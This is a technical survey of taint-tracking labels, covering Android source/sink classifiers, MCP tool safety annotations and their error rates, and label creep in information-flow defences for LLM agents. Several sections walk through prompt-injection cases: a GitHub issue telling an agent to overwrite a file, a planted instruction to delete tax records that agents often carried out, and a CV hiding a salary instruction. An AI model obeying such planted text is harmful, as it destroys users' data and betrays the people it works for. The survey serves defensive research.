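One researcher and an experienced developer checked the 47 sources by hand, using the documentation. The sources were few enough to check this way, as are the agent tools that Microsoft expects developers to label. The errors had survived because nobody had checked the sources before, or at least nobody had reported the results.

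### SuSi, a program that writes the lists

Android 4.2 had about 110,000 methods, far too many for anyone to check by hand, and each new version adds more. *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks* (Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden, 2014) therefore introduced SuSi, which learns from labelled methods and classifies the rest as sources, sinks or neither.

The researchers labelled 779 methods by hand. SuSi compares methods by 144 features, including whether a method's name starts with "get", what type of value it returns, and whether that value comes from another method whose name starts with "read". No single feature is decisive, since many sources start with "get" but so do many methods that return nothing private.

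The researchers tested SuSi with tenfold cross-validation. They split the labelled methods into ten groups, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The table gives the results obtained without information about app permissions, which was not available for most of Android.

| Class | Share of the examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
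| Sources | 13% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Sinks | 22% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Neither | 65% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Average, weighted by share | 100% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

The average is higher than the scores for sources and sinks because 65% of the examples belonged to the easiest class, "neither". The researchers also checked SuSi's output by hand on two small Google libraries outside its training data, and at least 96% of the methods it listed were correct. In about 11,000 malware samples, they found more than 900 source methods in use, many of which were missing from existing trackers' lists.

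SuSi defines a source as any method that brings in changeable data from a shared resource, such as a file or the phone's hardware, whether or not the data is private. It tries to pick out the private data afterwards. A method can therefore be correctly labeled a source in the test and still be useless for finding privacy leaks.

### A score of 91% and a list that was mostly wrong

In *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation*, Samhi, Kober and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on SuSi with CoDoC, a neural network that reads a method's full code and documentation. They defined a source more narrowly, as a method that returns private data, and labelled 1,015 methods accordingly. In tenfold cross-validation on these methods, CoDoC reached an F-measure of 91%, compared with 87% for SuSi trained on the same examples.

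They then let CoDoC classify Android's methods and checked a random sample of 100 listed sources and 100 listed sinks.

| CoDoC's list | Precision in cross-validation | Precision in the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 82% | 10% |
| Sinks | 93% | 44% |

Part of the drop is due to how rare sources are. They made up 23% of the labelled examples, but probably only about 4% of the 46,000 or so methods that CoDoC could read. The published figures imply that CoDoC misclassified about 6% of non-sources as sources in cross-validation. At that rate, its list would have contained about 2,500 wrong entries and 1,500 right ones, for a precision of about 37%.

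The real list had 15,105 sources. If 90% were wrong, as in the sample, CoDoC had misclassified about 31% of non-sources as sources, five times the rate in the test. The choice of examples probably explains the difference. Randomly chosen methods would have included very few sources, so the researchers took well-known sources and sinks from earlier papers and added methods that SuSi had flagged. Their examples of "neither" were therefore methods that SuSi had wrongly flagged, and CoDoC had no examples from the much larger group that SuSi had correctly ignored. Cross-validation could not reveal this gap because the test groups came from the same collection.

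Some of the errors would be obvious to a person. One list of sources includes a method that always returns zero, as its documentation states. SuSi classified a method that deals with the position of scroll indicators as a source of text messages. Samhi and colleagues conclude that a classifier is unlikely to learn what counts as private from a method's code and description alone, even with better training data.

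FlowDroid, run on 500 popular apps with CoDoC's lists, reported 71,211 flows. About 72% of them, some 51,000, started at `StringBuilder.toString()`, a wrongly listed source that returns whatever text the program has just put together. Thousands of other wrong entries produced no reports. FlowDroid reported 153,558 flows with the lists from SuSi's original version and 3,410 with those from the version trained on the new examples. Most of the sources and sinks involved were wrong with both SuSi versions.

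The share of wrong entries on a list is therefore a poor predictor of the number of false alarms, which depends more on how often programs use the wrongly labelled methods.

### Kinds of wrong label

The errors in these studies fall into five groups.

| Kind of error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | Trackers did not list the method that returns a phone's Wi-Fi hardware address | Missed leak |
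| Outdated entry | A tracker treats the system log as open to every app, although Android has since protected it | False alarm |
| Entry too broad | A tracker marks the output of every method in Android's telephone class | False alarm |
| Mistaken entry | FlowDroid listed a method that creates an empty message | False alarm |
| Right label depends on context | One method returns either a password field or a button | Missed leak or false alarm |

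Missing entries were common even for methods that malware used often. Rasthofer and colleagues compared three existing trackers on 18 of the most frequently used sources and sinks. TaintDroid, a dynamic tracker, covered nine. A set of rules for the commercial analyser Fortify covered eight, and SCanDroid covered three. Eight of the 18 were on none of the lists, including the method that returns all accounts registered on the phone.

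An attacker can look for such gaps. The researchers wrote an app that worked out the phone's rough location from the identity of the nearest mobile mast and saved it in a file that other apps could read. None of the four trackers they tried reported the leak. Some sources don't fit the usual kind of list. An app can ask Android to deliver raw GPS data to one of its own methods, so the location arrives as an argument rather than as the result of a call. SuSi can't find these sources.

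Lists go out of date in two ways. New versions of Android add sources that an old list doesn't include, such as those for near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. Android can also make an old sink safe, as it did with the system log, which apps have needed authorisation to read since version 4.1. Eight of the ten real flows that FlowDroid reported in the fake banking app only wrote private data to this log.

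TaintDroid's labels for the telephone class were too broad because they also covered `toString`, which here returns only an identifier for the object in memory. Narrowing an entry is simple if the harmless methods have different names, but harder when a single method returns both private and harmless data.

The method `findViewById`, for instance, returns whichever part of the screen the app asks for. By default, FlowDroid marks the result only if it is a password field, so it misses private details that users type into ordinary fields. Marking every input field would catch those details, but Rasthofer and colleagues warn that it can cause many false alarms.

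Experts also disagree about individual methods. Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden included `openConnection` among the frequently used sources and sinks that trackers should cover. Five years later, Luo, Bodden and Späth said it was inappropriate as either, although Bodden had co-written the earlier paper. The method doesn't send anything by itself, but an app can put stolen data in the web address and open the connection in the next step. Whether the method should count as a sink depends on whether the tracker also monitors that step.

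People can correct missing, outdated and mistaken entries by editing the list, but a list of method names is not enough when the right label changes from one call to the next. The tracker then needs a label for each result. SEP-1913 would provide a place for such labels in MCP, but the server's developer would still have to write code that chooses the right one each time.

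## How many agent tools carry labels, and how many labels are right

MCP has had four safety hints since March 2025, and a developer can fill them in with a few lines of code. In 2026, researchers found that between 18% and 74% of tools were annotated, depending on which servers they looked at. Fewer researchers have checked whether the annotations are correct.

### A random sample of MCP servers

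Anyone can publish a server in the official MCP registry, and many of the servers listed there don't start, so most studies use servers already known to work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) instead took a random sample of 400 from 7,258 servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried once to start each server and get its list of tools, without supplying passwords or making repairs.

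| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start properly | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed a password or key | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 1,626 of these (58.8%) had no safety annotations. One server had no tools. Afsar found that 72 of the other 194 had annotations on every tool and the remaining 122 had none, which suggests that developers decide once for the whole server whether to add annotations.

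Suppose someone connects an agent to three servers drawn independently from this population.

all three annotated: (72/194)³ ≈ 5%

none annotated: (122/194)³ ≈ 25%

In the remaining 70% of cases, the agent has a mixture. From sampling error alone, the 5% could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Real users also don't pick servers at random, and someone who sticks to well-maintained ones may do better.

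Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, some popular and others written as reference examples. Sixteen of them ran, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make MCP servers look better than they are. That is plausible, but 16 servers are weak evidence. When each server annotates all of its tools or none, adding or removing two servers can change the result by more than ten percentage points.

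In another sample of popular servers, however, few tools had labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 servers from GitHub, chosen by starting with those that had the most stars. Only 325 of their 1,856 tools, or 17.5%, used annotations. Popularity is evidently a poor guide to whether a server has labels.

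Afsar's figures leave out the 53 servers that needed a password. A server usually needs one because it connects to somebody's account, so these are probably the servers that handle the most private data. Including them would raise the share of annotated servers from 37% to 51% if all 53 annotate their tools, or lower it to 29% if none do.

### One publisher with 44,227 tools

Servers that run on a company's own machines seem to label their tools much more often. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov contacted all 9,234 remote addresses in the registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). They received lists of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, and 74% of the tools had at least one of the four hints. But a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one.

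| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| The most common combination of hints | 39.9% | 7.3% |

The most common combination of labels describes a tool as read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov identify it as the publisher's template. The template may well be right for many of these tools, but a filled-in field doesn't show that anyone thought about the tool.

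Many of the hints also add no information. `destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of all tools, but it is meaningful only for tools that change things. On most tools that have it, it just confirms that a read-only tool destroys nothing. Only 12.9% of all tools have an informative `destructiveHint`, and 3.1% use it to warn that the tool may destroy something. Both shares barely change when the largest publisher's tools are excluded.

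Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 77% used more than one combination of hints. Their developers (or their software) therefore did distinguish between tools, which suggests some care. Trofimov and Novikov never called a tool or compared a hint with the code behind it, so their study can't show whether those distinctions were correct.

Without the one publisher, roughly half of tools have no annotations in both this count and Afsar's. Even a fully annotated server may lack the labels FIDES needs, because none of MCP's four hints indicates whether a tool returns secrets.

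### Descriptions that don't match the code

Checking a label means comparing it with what the tool's code does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, made a comparison of this kind for 10,240 MCP servers. They looked at written descriptions, though, and not at the four hints. Their software, MCPDiFF, works in three steps:

1. It traces which functions in the server's code call which others.
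2. A language model summarizes what each chain of functions does. It also lists the features described in the server's README file and similar documents.
3. The software converts both sets of summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then measures how much of what the code does also appears in the description.

| Match between description and code | Servers | Share |
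|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80–100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40–80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues count the last two rows, nearly 14% of servers, as substantial mismatches.

MCPDiFF scores how many of a server's features its description covers, regardless of how dangerous the missing ones are, so its results don't give the share of servers with false annotations. If a server has 20 functions and its README accurately describes 19 but omits one that deletes files, its match is 95% and it lands in the second-best group, while a server whose README omits a dozen harmless helper functions could land in the worst. Also, a function in the code is not necessarily a tool that an agent can call.

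Li and colleagues found serious omissions in the documentation of individual servers. The documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a share-trading service, didn't mention that it can place and cancel orders. The documentation for zerops-mcp described its GitHub connection as read-only, but the code included a function that changes user information. The zerops-mcp case comes closest to a false `readOnlyHint`. However, they report no hand check of how often MCPDiFF was right, so the error rate of the 14% figure is unknown.

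Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested MCPDiFF by rebuilding it from its published description and running it on 197 tools whose descriptions people had confirmed to be wrong. It caught 90 of them, or 46%. It missed some because it is designed to ignore features that are described but missing from the code. On artificial examples, it caught 38 of 40 tools that secretly sent data out, but only 11 of 40 whose descriptions overstated what they could do. The test didn't measure false alarms, so the true share of mismatched servers could be higher or lower than 14%.

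Shi and colleagues' own checker, DCIChecker, gives a language model the description and code of one tool at a time. It prompts the model once to confirm that they match and once to find a mismatch. If the answers differ, a third prompt is used to decide. In 2,214 Python servers, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a description, or 11.2%. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

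The researchers then reviewed 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. They found that 192 of the flagged tools and five of the unflagged ones were inconsistent. Their reported recall of 97% applies to this sample, in which half the tools are flagged. In the full collection, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by eight to one, so missed inconsistencies lower recall more.

correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

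missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

By this estimate, about 13% of the tools with descriptions have a wrong or misleading one. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only five misses.

Most of these errors would not help an attacker. The most common, 35% of the total, is a description that includes something the tool can't do. Other descriptions are for a different job altogether, such as weather forecasting for a tool that looks up exchange rates. About a quarter of the flagged tools have side effects that are missing from the description, such as changing files, sending data out or using a lot of computing power. That is about 470 tools, or 2.8% of all tools with descriptions.

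Some descriptions that overstate what a tool does are also dangerous. One trading tool is described as asking for the user's explicit approval, but it submits the order without asking. A PDF converter is described as working locally, but it uploads the file to an outside company. If the converter's developer believed the description when filling in `openWorldHint`, that hint is wrong too. But a developer could also have written a misleading description and a correct hint, and the study does not compare descriptions with hints.

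The 8% of servers with the most errors (183 servers) account for 60% of the inconsistent tools, and errors within one server tend to be of the same kind. Finding one inconsistent tool is therefore a reason to check the rest of the server.

### Destructive tools marked as safe

The closest thing to a direct audit of wrong hints is *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used a script to find tools that looked destructive in 1,000 code repositories from the MCP registry. They then had two language models read the code of 366 of these tools, with a third to settle disagreements. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and 269 of the 366 met that definition.

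After adjusting for sampling, the researchers calculated that 5.4% of the destructive tools would run without anyone's approval even if every host (the application in which the agent runs) asked the user before calling any tool not annotated as safe. These tools were annotated as read-only or non-destructive, and their servers had no confirmation step of their own. When the researchers added destructive tools that the script had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

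For comparison, an estimated 20% of all destructive tools carry a destructive annotation and have no other safeguard. That makes roughly one wrong hint for every two right ones in this group, but the 20% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6% to 44%.

Some of the wrong hints may only reflect a different definition. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message, so an honest developer could mark an email tool as non-destructive, while Yao and colleagues would count it as destructive. When two people rechecked 60 of the tools, they were sure about 56 and disagreed with the models on five. In all five, the people considered the action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project, but the models had called it destructive.

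Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. If most of those were labeled non-destructive, they could account for much of the 5.4%. A `readOnlyHint` on a tool that sends email would still be false, but the 5.4% combines errors in both hints. The error rate for honest labels on destructive tools is therefore only a rough estimate.

The missing labels are less ambiguous. An estimated 70% of destructive tools (interval 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step in the server.

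In taint-tracking terms, this audit covers sinks. It did not test `openWorldHint`, the hint closest to a source label, so it doesn't measure how often tools that bring in strangers' text are labeled as not doing so. On Android, FlowDroid's default lists omitted most of the sources and most of the sinks that malware used.

### Careless and dishonest developers

Careless and dishonest developers can write the same false label, but their errors follow different patterns. Careless developers make some tools look safer than they are and others more dangerous, for example by leaving the hints off a read-only tool. A dishonest developer has no reason to make a tool look more dangerous, and needs only one false label to make a harmful tool look safe.

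Most of the evidence is consistent with carelessness. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for at least one parameter, an input the agent has to supply, and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns. Neither fault seems to benefit anyone. Wang and colleagues attribute such faults to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

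MCP's Python toolkit can copy a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function. Shi and colleagues suggest that some descriptions are missing because developers don't know this and leave the comment out. They also avoid accusing individual developers of bad intent, because documentation goes out of date on its own.

But developers have a reason to oversell. When Wang and colleagues offered language models several servers that did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A persuasive description brings a server more use whether or not it is true. Developers have a similar reason to add a hint that a tool is safe, since it can spare users a confirmation dialog.

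Companies that review servers before listing them often find missing or incorrect labels. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* gives missing annotations as the top reason for rejecting submissions to its directory, at 30% of rejections. OpenAI calls incorrect or missing action labels "a common cause of rejection" for plugins. These developers submitted their work for review, so most were probably not trying to hide anything. Neither company's statement includes the number of submissions that passed, so neither gives an error rate.

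Dishonest labels are much harder to count. Audits of descriptions rely on public source code, but the operator of a hosted server can run code that differs from the repository or publish no code. According to Afsar, half of the servers in the registry in August 2026 were available only in hosted form. Operators can also change a server after an accurate audit.

Li and colleagues point out that Android checks an app's permissions regardless of how its developer describes it, which gives phone users some protection against a misleading description. An MCP server that runs on the user's computer often has broad access to that computer and few restrictions.

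An error rate measured on ordinary servers is therefore little help in estimating the risk from a malicious one. If honest developers mislabel 10% of destructive tools, an attacker who can only plant text has to find an agent that uses one of the mislabeled tools, but an attacker who publishes a server can write the false label themselves.

### What happens when a label is missing

If an agent is connected to three randomly chosen servers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one has no annotations. The agent's permissions then depend on how its software treats a missing label.

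MCP assumes the worst. According to Model Context Protocol, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that changes things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties. FIDES, when Microsoft released it in May 2026, did the reverse and treated data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. (APPA does neither, and records the label as unknown until a check needs it.)

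Suppose the developer of Microsoft's agent that sorts GitHub issues has configured `write_file` to refuse untrusted content but has forgotten to label `read_issue`. An attacker opens an issue containing an instruction to overwrite a configuration file.

If the label is forgotten, FIDES treats the issue as trusted and public by default. The framework hides only untrusted text from the main model, so the model receives the attacker's instruction in full. If the model follows it and calls `write_file`, the framework allows the call because the run is still marked as trusted.

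A client that follows MCP's assumptions would first ask the user to approve `read_issue`, since an unannotated tool might destroy something. It would then treat the issue as possibly untrusted. If it also carried that status forward, as FIDES does, it would block `write_file` or ask the user again.

Now suppose someone forgot to label a tool that reads the company's own style guide. The FIDES default happens to be right, and the agent can then correct a file. Under the cautious rule, reading the guide makes the run untrusted, so the framework blocks a harmless edit.

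| Tool with the forgotten label | Treated as trusted | Treated as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Reads issues that strangers write | Attack goes through unnoticed | Attack blocked |
| Reads the company's style guide | Harmless edit goes through | Harmless edit blocked |

The cautious rule exposes a missing label quickly, because somebody's work stops and the developer has a reason to look for the cause. Under the permissive rule, the agent works normally until an attack succeeds. Microsoft listed its default among the limitations of the May release and asked developers whether they would prefer unlabelled tools to count as untrusted.

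MCP's cautious assumption often has no effect, because clients are free to ignore it. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits handle an ordinary tool call by default. Thirty-two run it without any approval step. Only one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, generally uses the annotations to decide whether to ask for approval. Seven others ask before ordinary calls, with a few exceptions, such as VS Code not asking for tools marked read-only. The remaining one lets a language model decide.

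A correct label has no effect if the host doesn't act on it. Yao and colleagues built a small note-keeping server with a delete tool correctly labeled as destructive, and connected the server to agents built with four toolkits. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete an old draft. The list ended with a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records as well. In 400 runs across five inexpensive models, the agents tried to delete the tax records 180 times and succeeded every time.

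The researchers paired every host with every destructive tool their script had found, and in 74.9% of those pairs the tool runs without approval. If all 41 hosts followed MCP's assumption and asked the user about every tool not annotated as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. Missing labels would then only lead to extra questions for the user, and the remaining danger would come from tools wrongly marked as safe.

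The cautious rule would add many approval requests. Some of the tools the script flagged as possibly destructive turned out to be harmless. Users currently have to approve calls in 19.9% of the pairings of a host with one of these harmless tools. Under the cautious rule, the share would rise to 82.4%.

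## How labels spread to data that does not need them

Even an agent whose tools all carry correct labels will sometimes block harmless work, because trackers pass labels on to data that doesn't need them. This over-tainting is called label creep when it builds up over a run. Programmers ran into the problem long before language models, particularly when tracking labels through branches and pointers.

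### Branches and crashes

The Android trackers mostly ignored implicit flows, in which a secret affects a result by deciding which branch of a program runs. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, measured what happens when a tracker follows them. Their tracker, JLift, reads Java code without running it and, like Fenton's Data Mark Machine, labels the program's current position as well as its data. Anything the program writes inside a branch that depends on a secret therefore becomes secret, even here:

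```
if h == 0 then l := 1 else l := 1
```

`l` is always 1, so it reveals nothing about the secret `h`, but the tracker still raises an alarm.

Few real programs contain such a line. Most of JLift's false alarms concerned crashes that could never happen, as in this simplified login program:

```
if acceptKey(user, key):         // secret: is the key valid?
    server.sendMessage(reply)    // crashes if server is missing
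```

If `server` were missing, the program would crash only for valid keys, and an outsider who saw the crash would learn that the key was valid. JLift therefore raises an alarm unless it can prove that `server` exists. The programmer may know that the program always creates `server` at start-up, but JLift's check for missing objects covers only local variables, so it often can't prove this.

The researchers ran JLift on three login methods from J2SSH, a library for remote access, and three functions from Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library. They labelled passwords, keys and similar data as secret, and everything visible to an outsider as public. They checked the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as false if the program could never take the path JLift had reported. The row for other exceptions below gives their totals minus the causes they listed.

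| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copied directly | 17 | 0 |
| Ordinary branch on a secret | 46 | 14 (30%) |
| Five common runtime errors, such as a missing object | 757 | 706 (93%) |
| Other exceptions | 67 | 5 (7%) |
| Total | 887 | 725 (82%) |

Turning off implicit flows would have removed every false alarm, along with most of the real leaks. Counting only the 162 real leaks that JLift found:

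explicit flows only: precision 17/17 = 100%, recall 17/162 ≈ 10%

all flows: precision 162/887 ≈ 18%, recall 162/162 = 100%

Many of the real leaks were also of little use to an attacker. For example, the length of an encrypted message depended on the length of the original. Some login messages revealed that a username was valid, but only after the user had entered the right password. The researchers chose programs likely to have implicit leaks, so ordinary code would probably yield even fewer useful alarms.

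In one encryption routine, JLift flagged nearly every line, and the researchers confirmed by hand that none of them could fail. Programmers who use Jif, the language JLift is based on, have to deal with such alarms before their code will compile. Civitas, a voting system written in Jif, has 568 empty error handlers in roughly 13,000 lines of code, and in 429 of them the programmers named the error `imposs`.

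Some agent defences use the same technique. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, and gives each step the labels of its inputs plus a label for the current position in the plan. Agents need this more than phone apps do, because an injected instruction can make an agent send a file without any of the attacker's words appearing in the message. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that ignoring control flow gives the weakest protection where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a prompt.

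### Lookups through pointers

A tracker that follows only copied values also loses marks when a program uses marked data to look something up. Suppose a security tool marks everything the user types to catch malware that records keystrokes. The keyboard sends a number for each key, and the operating system finds the matching letter in a table.

```
letter = layout[key]
```

When a program uses the marked value `key` to look up a letter in an unmarked table, the letter is unmarked, so the tracker loses the keystroke immediately. Pointer tainting prevents this by marking whatever the program reads from a memory address that depends on marked data.

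Now suppose the user presses a shortcut key to switch windows.

```
window = windows[key]
title = window.title
next = window.next
```

The keystroke selected `window`, so the rule marks `window` and everything the program reaches through it. That includes the window's title and the next window in the list, which leads to another, and so on. None of this data contains anything the user typed. If a harmless program then sends a window title over the network, the tool reports a keylogger.

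Slowinska and Bos criticised pointer tainting in 2009. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) summarises their criticism as serious, inherent false positives and false negatives, and replies that many of their arguments apply only to malware analysis, not to the technique's main use, which is stopping attacks that corrupt a program's memory. Slowinska and Bos (2010) responded with *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, subtitled *But We All See the Point of Tainting*. They objected to the pointer rule, not to taint tracking in general.

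The dispute shows that a propagation rule can be useful for one purpose and too noisy for another. To catch a keylogger, a tracker has to follow typed text through the whole operating system, where lookups are common. An agent's tracker has a similarly broad scope, since it has to follow a stranger's text through everything the agent does.

### One web page and a harmless email

A better analysis of ordinary code can sometimes prove that a branch can't crash or that a lookup is harmless. A language model has no such code to analyse, and in principle every word of its input can affect every word of its output. The only rule that never loses a label is the cautious one in FIDES, which gives the output the labels of all the input. Costa and colleagues call it sound but possibly "overly conservative".

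Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether it will rain on Saturday and then to email a colleague, Dana, that Monday's meeting has moved to 3 pm. The email tool blocks any call that untrusted text may have influenced.

| Step | What the agent does | Label of the run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the user's request | Trusted |
| 2 | Opens a weather page | Untrusted |
| 3 | Tells the user that it will rain | Untrusted |
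| 4 | Tries to email Dana about the meeting | Untrusted, so the software blocks the email |

Dana's name and the new time both came from the user, and the weather page affected neither. The software would have allowed the email if the agent had sent it before opening the page. Keeping the page in a hidden variable, as FIDES can, or reading it in a separate branch, as APPA can, would also have avoided the block.

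Suppose the user had instead asked the agent to tell Dana that Saturday's picnic is off if the forecast is bad. The run would have the same label at step 4, but the label would be justified, because whoever controls the weather page decides whether Dana gets the message. A rule based only on what the model has read can't distinguish these two emails.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an input to a language model has no visible effect on the output. The study covered 2,842 places in open-source programs where the code fills in a prompt and calls a model. Depending on the model, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect, so the cautious rule is right about most labels at a single call.

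The errors compound when one call's output becomes the next call's input. If 87% of inputs matter at each call, independently of the other calls, the first input still matters after five calls in about half of cases (0.87⁵ ≈ 50%), but the cautious rule keeps its label every time. An agent's prompt usually contains more leftover material than these short templates, so the share of unneeded labels is probably higher.

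Labels can also outlast the run. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for agents that stores labels alongside the files the agent writes. This should prevent the kind of error Shar made with n8n, where the mark disappeared in a database. But Flowsh uses one label for everything that happens inside the shell. If a script downloads an untrusted page and also saves a list of public holidays, the list will still be labeled untrusted when a later session opens it.

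### Changing how agents are connected

Dividing the work among several agents can limit label creep, so that a label picked up by one doesn't affect the rest. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how much this can help in a simulation without a language model. Most of their tests used 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others.

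The researchers assigned the calls to agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received information from an agent with a sensitive label, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They measured the harm as

loss = tool calls with a sensitive label / all tool calls

They then compared different ways of connecting five agents. The baseline was an ideal layout in which every pair of agents that needed to exchange data had a direct link. With four sensitive calls, the loss is at least 4/20, or 20%, even if no label spreads.

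| Layout | Extra loss compared with the ideal, four sensitive calls |
|---|---|
| Mesh: every agent linked to every other | About 0 points |
| Ring: each agent linked to two neighbours | About 3 points |
| Hierarchy: managers pass data between agents | About 4 points |
| Star: one coordinator passes on all data | About 5 points |

In a task with 20 calls, 5 points is one extra call with a sensitive label. The star layout does worst because the coordinator handles everybody's data. Once it has passed on a salary, it adds the sensitive label to everything it sends later, including a lunch menu. Across the nine layouts other than the ideal, those with a higher share of possible links tended to have lower loss (rank correlation −0.96).

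Someone has to monitor each extra link. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. The researchers suggest a random network as a compromise, since one of their settings would need 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But the network they generated at that setting had about 70% of a mesh's links, so its good result doesn't show that a much sparser network would do as well.

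Using more agents and concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents each lowered the loss. But neither these changes nor the ideal layout stopped labels from spreading. If one agent looks up a salary and then books a meeting room, the booking gets the sensitive label even though it doesn't use the salary. A direct link to another agent can't help, because the label spreads inside a single agent's memory. The researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

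The simulation is probably more reliable for ranking layouts than for estimating how much work they would block. A sensitive label doesn't necessarily block a call, and some of the labels counted as losses were justified. Real agents may also order their calls in a way that avoids some of the spread.

### Keeping only the labels that matter

Several research groups have tried to remove the labels of inputs that didn't influence the output. Costa and colleagues describe one such method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced the model's response and has the model regenerate the response from them alone. The new response carries only those messages' labels and is about as useful as the original.

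In the example with Dana, the method would ideally discard the weather page and produce the same email from the user's request. Writing the response again adds protection, because the second version can't copy anything from a discarded page. But the method uses every message to decide which ones to keep, so a discarded page may have affected that decision. This is another implicit flow, and the new label doesn't reflect it.

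Researchers at Columbia University instead measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, make small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model. They then estimate how much the probabilities of the next word shift. A large shift means that a lot of information flows from the passage to the output. For a single input number and a single output number, their approximation reduces to

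I = ½ log₂(1 + τa²) bits

where a is the sensitivity of the output and τ is the variance of the changes, with the random noise in the output set to 1. If τ = 1, the flow is 0 bits when a = 0 and about 1.7 bits when a = 3. The full version replaces a with a matrix that covers all the numbers in the passage.

In the paper's example, an agent screens job applicants for an employer that requires five years of experience with Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience hides in a CV an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow to the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

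Someone still has to choose how many bits justify a label. In this example, a threshold of 50 bits would catch the attack without labeling the neutral text. A threshold of 10 would label almost everything, and one of 90 would miss the attack.

Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall for GIF on three sets of agent tests. They then use a small language model to clear the harmless flows that GIF flagged. With this second step, GIF matched or beat GPT-5.5 used as a judge, at less than an eightieth of the cost. They also proved, in the proof checker Lean, that under certain conditions GIF doesn't underestimate the flow caused by very small changes to a given prompt. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as replacing one instruction with another.

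This limitation matters most when a model is confident. If the model has two possible answers, its sensitivity to small changes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer.

p = 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

p = 0.99: 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

At 99% confidence, the signal is about 25 times weaker. If a CV makes the model almost certain that a candidate should be rejected, small changes to the CV barely move the output, and GIF may find little flow even though the CV decided the result. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs, the model Qwen3-8B gave all other words combined less than 1% of the probability.

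They compared GIF with their own tool, Sightline, on that model. When they set GIF to miss 5% of real flows overall, all its misses were among the most confident fifth of outputs, where it missed 27.4%. It also still reported 88.9% of the flows that weren't real. (The researchers built their own version of GIF for this comparison.)

Methods that delete an input to see what changes can instead miss the influence of information that appears in more than one input. If a web page and an email contain the same phone number, deleting either one may change nothing, so neither appears to have influenced the output. In a test with duplicated text, one such method did little better than chance on some models.

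### Sightline and the choice of an error rate

Sightline uses attention, the weights a model gives to each earlier part of the text. Heavy attention doesn't prove that the model used a passage, so the researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognise patterns that indicate real use. They then chose what share of real flows they were willing to miss and used further examples to set Sightline's threshold to match that share.

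When set to miss about 1% of real flows, Sightline removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unneeded labels on calls from programs that were not in its training data. The best of the other methods removed between 22.4% and 37.7%, depending on the model. To miss no real flows, Sightline would have to keep every label, as FIDES does.

The researchers also tested Sightline on an agent under attack in AgentDojo. They used 120 tool calls from 106 runs, with 517 input-call pairs, and set the acceptable miss rate to 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, compared with 38.3% for the next best method, and missed 3.9% of real flows on average over the runs.

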